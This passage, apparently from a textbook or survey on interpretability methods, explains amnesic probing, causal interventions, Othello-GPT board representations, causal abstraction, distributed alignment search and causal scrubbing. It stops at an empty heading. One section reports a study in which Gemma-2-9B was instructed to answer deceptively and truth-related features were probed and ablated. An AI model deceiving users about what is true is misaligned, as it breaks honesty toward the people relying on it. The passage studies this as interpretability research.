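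Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new classifier on the projected activations, removed its directions too, and repeated the process. They stopped when a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

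Removing hundreds of directions would harm a model whatever they encoded. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
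| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing random directions did far less damage. The results for grammatical relations are weaker evidence, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations left little information for the output layer, whether or not those dimensions were chosen at random.

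The probe could easily read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, but BERT apparently did not need them to predict words. The probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information lowered its score by only 0.8 to 1.5 points.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to reveal anything but a very strong correlation, though. The damage also depended on how many directions the experimenters removed, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence for their conclusion that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property.

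A second control tested whether the procedure had removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%. With grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information too.

BERT evidently needs part of speech mainly to predict small grammatical words, which its average accuracy would not have shown. When the word was hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

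Removal from an earlier layer is less permanent. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently make the remaining information linearly readable again. As with self-repair, a small effect on behaviour may therefore mean that the network recovered the removed information.

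### Three conditions for a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science ask for more than encoding and use before they say that a part of a system represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions and an experiment for each:

| Condition | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property. | Train a probe and check that it succeeds on new inputs. |
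| Use: the network uses that information for its task. | Reduce the information, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the output gets worse. |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. | Change the activations to encode the true value, and check that the output improves. |

Amnesic probing tests the first two conditions. Harding adds misrepresentation because researchers also want to explain a network's mistakes. Suppose BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Its activations may represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activations until probes for part of speech classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word.

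It is difficult to remove one property from a representation without changing others. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb must agree with "man", not "children". If a researcher removes grammatical number and BERT no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", BERT may have been using number, or the removal may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties make nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention.

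Researchers cannot test every other property, or every way later layers might use the activations. A probe is only a proxy for those layers, and Harding regards the choice of suitable probes as an open problem. In practice, researchers train several probes and require the intervention to work on all of them, so whether something counts as a representation becomes a matter of degree.

### Erasing a property or changing it

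In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well real interventions meet these demands. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden, and intervened on BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number. They then used a separate set of probes to measure completeness, which is how thoroughly the intervention changed the represented number of the subject, and selectivity, which is how little it changed that of the other noun, "keys". Both run from 0 to 1.

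Some interventions tried to erase the number and others to set it to the opposite value. For an intervention that sets the subject to plural, completeness is the probability p that the checking probe then gives to "plural". For erasure, the ideal is a probe that can't decide, so

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|

In the final layer, the results at each method's best setting were:

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
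|---|---|---|
| Erase the number (the projection from amnesic probing) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Set the opposite number, using a linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Set the opposite number, using the best non-linear method | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Making any of these methods stronger eventually reduced its selectivity. The two linear methods used the same classifiers, so their difference in completeness came from how the experimenters used those classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence. But every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so activations with number erased correspond to no possible input.

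Part of the gap may come from the measurement. The probes used to check the erasure were not trained on erased activations, and the formula measures their confidence instead of their accuracy. If a probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every sentence, it no longer distinguishes singular from plural subjects, but the erasure would score only 0.1.

Setting a value also allows a more specific prediction than erasure does, and this advantage doesn't depend on this score. If BERT uses the subject's number, changing it should make BERT choose the opposite verb form. This happened at most settings of the linear method, where accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero. Erasing the number should only make accuracy fall towards 50%, which general damage could also cause. Interchange interventions go further by taking the new value from a real input.

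No method worked well in every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and the linear one in layers 10 to 12, so a method that suits one layer may give misleading results in another.

A failed attempt to change a property is harder to interpret. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tried to change the category a language model assigned to something, for example by subtracting a direction for France from the activations for "Paris" and adding one for Germany. This succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. In Qwen3 14B, they could read an organism's category with 80% accuracy but change the model's answer only 12% of the time. The model may make little use of the category, or it may use directions that the method didn't find.

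### A truth probe in Gemma

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing the probe's whole direction w from layer 20 flipped the model's answer on 18% of statements, so the direction affected behaviour.

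Next they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. Since h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

They ranked the features by the size of w · d, which measures how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's. They also ranked them by how strongly small changes in f affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

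Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. However, the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's reading. A researcher who explained the model's answers using the features closest to the probe would mostly have chosen the wrong ones.

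A feature that is rarely active contributes little to the probe's reading, even if its direction closely matches the probe's. When Tiwari and colleagues took activations into account and chose 16 features by their contribution to that reading, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe was therefore useful for choosing features, but the direction of its weights alone was a poor guide.

It is less clear what the shared features do. In one test of 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but ablation still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. The features may carry evidence that a statement is true, or they may simply bias the model towards answering "True". The effect also depended on how many features the experimenters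 removed, rising to 31% with 96 features and falling to 10% with all 126. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

### Latent reasoning models

Some language models do part of their reasoning in activations instead of written text. At each such reasoning step, the model feeds an activation vector, called a latent thought, back in as its next input. On problems that require finding a path through a network of linked concepts, researchers had found that the latent thoughts of a model called Coconut seemed to represent several possible next steps and gradually narrow them to the right one. On arithmetic problems, researchers could read intermediate results from the latent thoughts of another model, CODI.

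Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared both models with a control that used learned, fixed inputs in place of the thoughts, so nothing was fed back. The control showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut, and intermediate results could be read from its activations more often than from CODI's. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that feeding the thoughts back produces a search or a calculation.

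Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts. Coconut's accuracy barely fell on the path problems, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but on arithmetic it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. CODI's accuracy stayed at 80.0% on the path problems and fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic. The models might have compensated for the missing thoughts on the path problems, so they also ran the models on a different problem and substituted the thoughts from the original problem. This did nothing to bring back the original answer.

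So Coconut's apparent search occurred on a task for which it didn't need its thoughts. The arithmetic thoughts did matter, but this doesn't show that the models calculate with the intermediate results that researchers read from them, because removing a thought also removes any information that researchers didn't detect in it.

### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known example of the combined design uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs across the board.

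Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C5, E6", without the board or the rules. The moves it predicted were illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

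Li and colleagues suspected that the network computed the state of the board, so they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, little better than on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at its best layer, against 26.2% on the random network. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

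They then edited the board that the probe read. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the new board B′:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's penalty for B′)

Here α sets the size of each step. They made this change from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the old board from unedited information. If the rules allowed N moves on the edited board, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

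On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen a game that led to such a board, so these results are hard to explain by memorised sequences. The edits also had a more specific effect than a lesion would, changing the network's predictions to the right moves for a different position.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the non-linear probe in this experiment may have computed some of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly partly because discs were labelled black or white. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared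 with about 75% for the original labels.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. The non-linear probe could, so it had probably done the multiplication itself. The relative labels also suit the task, because the rules are the same for both players once each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours".

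*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these scores with a stricter baseline, which assumes that discs never change colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below that baseline, so where players had placed their discs could alone explain its success. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The new labels also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

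Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network computes the board state before using it to find legal moves. If it does, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. They therefore suggest that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones that work when the board is nearly full.

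### Whether Othello-GPT has a world model

The experiments started a debate about whether the network has a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as strong evidence that the network keeps an internal model of the board. The answer depends partly on how "world model" is defined. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), earlier researchers meant a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. An accurate and editable board nearly meets that definition. Someone who also expects the network to apply Othello's rules generally would want to know how it computes the board.

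Nanda and colleagues note that replaying the game one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, so OthelloGPT can't compute the board that way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the network relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One reader replied that this may be close to the best method available to a network of this design. Such a network would represent the board accurately without having any compact procedure for updating it.

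Researchers also disagree about how much the board represented in the activations affects the predicted moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences that would make board-game models choose illegal moves. The board that a probe read from the activations was a better guide to legality than the models' own predictions, and training a model together with such a probe hardly reduced its illegal moves. This suggests only a weak causal link between the board and the prediction. Li and colleagues' edits show that changing the represented board can change the predictions, but not that the network uses the board correctly in every position.

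### Where the hypotheses came in

Much of the Othello work was exploratory. Researchers could train probes at every layer and compare them with probes trained on a random network without a theory of how the network finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that looked only at one player's moves, which anyone might have noticed by examining the heads.

Other steps required a hypothesis. Li and colleagues had to guess that the board was worth looking for, and they needed the rules of Othello to predict what an edit should do. Nanda and colleagues changed the hypothesis about how the network labels discs, and a representation that had seemed essentially non-linear turned out to be linear. Their test of whether the network computed the board before the moves depended on a proposed sequence of steps. That test also revealed a problem with the simplest account, which *Automatically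 Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes as the network updating the board and then using it to predict moves.

The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it, but they provide much less evidence about the operations it performs. A network with one general procedure for finding legal moves and a network with hundreds of local rules could both respond correctly to the same edited board. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to specify each method's intermediate steps and edit those too.

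## Testing a proposed algorithm with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular sequence of steps. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small model and states which part of the network stands for each of the model's variables. She then makes matching changes to the model and the network and compares their outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out this procedure for trained networks, building on existing theories of how a detailed causal model relates to a simpler one.

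### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule, known as its mechanism, for computing its value from other variables. This one adds three numbers:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Running the model means setting the inputs a, b and c and applying the rules in order. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. Run(M) is the complete list of values that a model M produces in this way. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If S is fixed at 11, the output for (1, 2, 3) becomes 14, because the model no longer uses a and b.

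A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that connect them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) aim to find a shorter causal model, at Marr's algorithmic level, that people can follow and that is still true of the network.

### A network that adds three numbers

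Suppose a network with three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, has learned to add a, b and c without error. The output is the sum of h1 and h2, and h3 holds a copy of b that doesn't affect the output. A researcher could find this out from the weights of such a small network, but suppose she can only run experiments.

A probe reads b from h3 perfectly, yet lesioning h3 does nothing. So h3 encodes b, and the network doesn't use it there.

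Lesioning h1 ruins the sums, so the network does use h1. The researcher considers three hypotheses. The unit may carry a + b, a alone or b alone, and in each case whatever it leaves out reaches the output by another route. Each hypothesis predicts an exact answer for the input (1, 2, 3), where the correct sum is 6:

| h1 carries | Other routes carry | Answer with h1 set to zero | Answer with h1 taken from (4, 7, 6) |
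|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | c | 3 | 14 |
| a | b + c | 5 | 9 |
| b | a + c | 4 | 11 |

If the researcher records only accuracy, she learns only that h1 matters, because 3, 5 and 4 are all wrong. She can rule out two of the hypotheses with the same single lesion by recording the answer itself, because she worked out beforehand which wrong answer each hypothesis implies.

The predictions for the lesion depend on the extra assumption that an activation of zero stands for the number zero. If h1 stores a + b + 10 and the output layer subtracts the 10, setting h1 to zero gives −7. None of the hypotheses predicted this, although the first is essentially right.

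The intervention in the last column of the table avoids this problem. The researcher runs the network on (4, 7, 6), records h1, and then sets h1 to that value while the network processes (1, 2, 3). This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The input being processed is the base, and the input that supplies the activation is the source. If h1 stores a + b + 10, its value on the source is 21. The output layer subtracts 10, and the network outputs 14, as the first hypothesis predicts.

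The choice of source also affects which hypotheses a test can distinguish. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. This pair can test whether the network adds the first two numbers first, since the answer should then be 12. But it can't distinguish the other two hypotheses in the table, because a and b are both 3 higher in the source, so both hypotheses predict 9. A researcher who has written down her hypotheses can notice this before running the experiment.

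### The alignment map and the matching condition

To compare an algorithm H with a network L, a researcher needs an alignment map. The map assigns a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and translates that part's activations into the variable's values. Under the first hypothesis, h1 stands for S, h2 stands for c, and h3 doesn't stand for any variable.

She can derive the translation by running both models on the same inputs, as Geiger and colleagues do in their 2025 framework. If S is 3 on some input, then h1's activation on that input means "S = 3". Sometimes this step alone refutes a hypothesis. If h1 actually carries a, it has the same activation on (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3), but under the first hypothesis that activation would have to mean both "S = 3" and "S = 6".

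The alignment map yields two functions. The function τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition that has to hold for every intervention i that ω can translate:

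τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the change first, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. If the two results always agree, H is a causal abstraction of L. For example, let i be the intervention that gives the network the input (1, 2, 3) and sets h1 to its value on (4, 7, 6). Then ω(i) gives the algorithm the same input and sets S to 11. The algorithm outputs 14, so the network must also output 14 to meet the condition. Setting the input counts as an intervention too, so the network must also give the right answers when only its input is set.

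The algorithm can be far simpler than the network. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand that first computes how different the shapes in each pair are, p and q, and then computes

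|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a very small number. The result is zero if both pairs match, negative if neither does, and positive if only one does. Nothing in the formula looks like a comparison of two truth values. But one can turn the network into the algorithm by ignoring some of its neurons, treating groups of others as single variables, and rounding their numbers off to "match" or "no match". Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map of this kind is a combination of those three operations.

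With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources, one for each pair's result. The paper's code confirmed that the algorithm and the network agree on every combination. A language model has too many combinations to run them all, so researchers test a sample.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly. The usual measure of how close they come is interchange-intervention accuracy:

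accuracy = interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / interchange interventions tested

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. The benchmark scores for finding a carried 1 in two language models were of this type. If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. When they differ, a network that gets every sum right can still score badly.

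In the adding network, suppose h1 carries a alone and the researcher tests the hypothesis that it carries a + b. With a source input of (a′, b′, c′), the algorithm predicts a′ + b′ + c and the network outputs a′ + b + c, so they agree only when b′ = b. If b is a random digit from 0 to 9, the false hypothesis scores 10%. If b is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, it scores 50%, and if b is 5 in every input, it scores 100%. The network and the hypothesis are the same in all three cases, so a score means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researcher used and how well a wrong hypothesis would have done on them.

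A researcher can also use the measure as a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the idea that having a certain causal structure just means responding to interventions in certain ways, and trains a network until it responds in those ways. Gupta and colleagues used a stricter version of this training to build their circuits into networks.

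### Distributed alignment search

The adding network was easy to study because each unit carried one quantity. In a trained network, a variable is more likely to lie along directions that involve many neurons, so a researcher who swaps the values of neurons can end up rejecting a correct algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden units. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. Its units are

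h1 = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h2 = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1), with a sum of about 1.88, passes.

Suppose a researcher thinks h1 represents the first input and h2 the second. She takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swaps in the source's h1. Her algorithm now has two true inputs, so it outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 remains 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

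The weights had rotated the inputs by 20°. If she rotates the activations back, she gets two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping the first of these and then restoring the original rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The network then answers "true", so the algorithm was right and only the alignment map was wrong.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher supplies the trained network, the algorithm, a layer to search, the number of dimensions k she thinks a variable occupies there, and many pairs of inputs. For each pair, DAS replaces the base activations with

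h′ = Rᵀ[D R h_source + (I − D) R h_base]

Here R rotates the activations into new coordinates and Rᵀ rotates them back. D keeps the k coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and I − D does the opposite. So h′ has the source's value for the variable and the base's value for everything else. DAS then compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make them agree more often. The final R specifies the directions that carry the variable, and the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on held-out pairs.

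If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own set of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further set for activity that has no effect on behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns how many dimensions to give each variable, instead of requiring k to be chosen by hand.

DAS, like a probe, learns directions from examples. Training a probe for b favors any direction that predicts b, so the probe could use h3. DAS training favors a direction only if swapping it changes the network's output as predicted, so it doesn't favor h3, because swapping h3 never changes the output.

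In 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary network on hierarchical equality and tested the algorithm that compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found directions for the two intermediate results with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody had matched the algorithm to groups of the network's neurons, but rotating the activation space made a match possible.

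DAS also reached 100% on a second task, for which Geiger and colleagues adapted a pretrained language model to decide whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word. The proposed algorithm had a variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, they found that the directions for this variable could be split into separate representations of the two words. The model had stored the words at that point, but apparently not the relation between them.

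The perfect score was still correct. In this task, the answer depends on the two words only through whether one entails the other. Swapping both words therefore has the same effect as swapping the relation, so the test could not distinguish between them. The problem 89 + 12 had the same ambiguity, since a site that seemed to hold the carried 1 might have held the two units digits. Geiger and colleagues found no such split in the hierarchical equality network, so they concluded that it computes whether each pair matches and stores the result. They needed a second, more detailed hypothesis to separate the two cases.

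DAS allows only rotations. Some restriction is necessary because unrestricted maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, but researchers disagree about how much. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to assume that networks represent everything linearly, since some small recurrent networks don't.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention normally tests whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. But a hypothesis about a network also implies that many swaps should make no difference. Causal scrubbing, invented by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, makes many of these swaps together and checks whether the network still works. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* presents the method as a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behaviour.

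The researcher supplies the algorithm, an alignment map and a set of inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 carries a + b, h2 carries c and h3 doesn't matter, and the base is (1, 2, 3). Scrubbing may take h1 from any input in which a + b is 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and h2 from any input in which c is 3, such as (5, 5, 3). It may take h3 from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If h1 instead carries a and h2 carries b + c, the network outputs 3 + 8 = 11. In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and chooses new inputs at every connection. It returns the share of the network's original performance that remains.

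Scrubbing replaces every activation, including those that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. This makes it stricter than an interchange intervention on h1 alone, which would not test whether h3 matters. But scrubbing can also miss errors that an interchange intervention would catch. Suppose someone proposes that h1 holds both a and b, but that the output uses it only for a and takes b from h3. Scrubbing would take h1 only from inputs with the same a and b, and h3 only from inputs with the same b. The network's answers would stay correct, so the hypothesis would pass even though the network never uses h3. An interchange intervention on h3 refutes it. With h3 taken from (4, 7, 6), the hypothesis predicts 1 + 7 + 3 = 11, but the network outputs 6.

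The difference arises because causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that the method never intervenes on the algorithm, so it never establishes that changes to the algorithm and changes to the network have matching effects.

### Older methods in the same framework

Geiger and colleagues' larger claim in that paper is that most methods for studying the inside of a network already test a causal abstraction, though often a very small one. They describe each method by the simple model it compares with the network:

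| Method | Simple model | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour only | Input → output | The outputs |
| Ablation, including erasing a concept | Input and an on–off switch, both leading to the output | The stated loss of ability when the switch is on, with other behaviour unchanged |
| Testing a circuit | The same, with a switch that cuts every connection outside the circuit | The behaviour the circuit is supposed to produce |
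| Patching to find what carries an effect | Input → hidden part → output | The full effect of changing the input, passing through the hidden part |
| DAS | Any algorithm with intermediate variables | The output after each swap |

Amnesic probing belongs in the second row. If a researcher removes part-of-speech information, the simple model's only variable is whether that information is present. The model has no variable for the part of speech itself, with values such as noun and verb. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a network uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used".

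If the only variable in a causal model of the adding network, besides input and output, is a switch that ablates h1, the researcher can predict only that sums will go wrong when she turns it on. If the model also contains S = a + b, and an activation of zero represents S = 0, she can predict that every answer will equal c. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, links ablation to testing whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and patching to testing whether it is sufficient. But h1 is necessary under all three hypotheses about it, so showing that it is necessary doesn't help to choose between them.

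Patching experiments usually compare two effects. The total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes from x to x′. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays at x and only the hidden part takes its value from x′. If the two are always equal, the input's entire effect on the output passes through the hidden part. This locates the information but does not show how the network computed it, because the simple model in the table has only one hidden variable.

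In causal abstraction, probes and sparse autoencoders supply coordinates for the activation space rather than an algorithm to test. A linear probe separates the directions that affect its output from those that don't. If the algorithm has a variable for the property the probe predicts, the directions that affect the output are a natural first guess at where that variable is. A sparse autoencoder also provides directions, but researchers still have to match them to variables. It never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so experiments on its features test a slightly altered network.

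In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. This can work even if the activations it changes are the same on every input, and then the model can't have been using them to process anything. A successful interchange intervention gives researchers a way to control the model, but they can also control it without having found a variable. Geiger and colleagues expect methods that never test interchange interventions to miss how a network reasons.

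Causal abstraction makes methods comparable, but their evidence is not equally strong. Although an ablation satisfies the same equation as a full test of an algorithm, the high-level model it tests has only one on/off variable.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

Every version of the method requires someone to propose the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", since the researcher first decides what the network might compute and then searches for where it does so. The search can take a lot of computation. A post by researchers at Stanford describes the number of possible alignments in a modern network as astronomically large, and recommends narrowing it down with probes and similar methods. Exploratory results are useful for this even if they are unreliable. After probing for b, the researcher would have looked in h3, but one interchange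 intervention would have shown her that h3 was the wrong place.

Failed tests can also lead to a better hypothesis. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a simple true-or-false fact about the input, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer, and DAS found an early site where swaps had the predicted effect 78% of the time. They then tested pairs of inputs in both directions and looked for large groups in which nearly every swap worked.

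In one group, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was the same as o₃. The site evidently carried o₃, which made it look as if it carried the answer on those inputs. Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the remaining steps. The result also favoured this algorithm over (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which always gives the same answers and so could not have been distinguished from it by testing behaviour. This is the closest the method has come to generating hypotheses, though the task was artificial and its three basic facts were known from the start.

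### Partial agreement

An intermediate score is hard to interpret, because a hypothesis that is roughly right on every input can score the same as one that is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct a list of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and uses that position to look up the answer.

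Only 24% of pairs of inputs agreed with this in both directions. But the hypothesis worked well when the statement was one of the first three or the last one, and badly when it was one of the six in between. The average alone would have given a researcher no reason to accept the hypothesis or to give it up. With the results for each position, Li and colleagues could say that the hypothesis describes what the model does at the ends of the list, and that the model must do something else, or something more, in the middle. Newell's warning about averaging over different methods applies to this score as much as to the score from a lesion experiment.

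High scores on part of the inputs need checking as well. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. Accuracy was 14.3% overall, but around 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities in a swap share a language, the language should stay the same, so swapping directions that have no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not represent language in general.

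The result also holds only for the inputs the researcher tested. If b is 5 in every input, nobody can tell whether h1 carries a or a + b, however many swaps they make. Geiger, Harding and Icard have a related worry about methods such as DAS, that a network may realise a variable only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. The more flexible the search, the more easily it can find directions that happen to work on those inputs. They suggest judging a proposed algorithm by whether it predicts what the system will do in new situations. For instance, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also solve it with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the variable that seemed to represent "same" represented something narrower.

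## Cases in which an algorithm was proposed and tested

Researchers have studied three tasks often enough to show what happens to a proposed algorithm after it is first published. Two are small mathematical problems that researchers trained networks to solve. The third is completing the sentence about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small learned to do from ordinary text.

### Addition on a clock face

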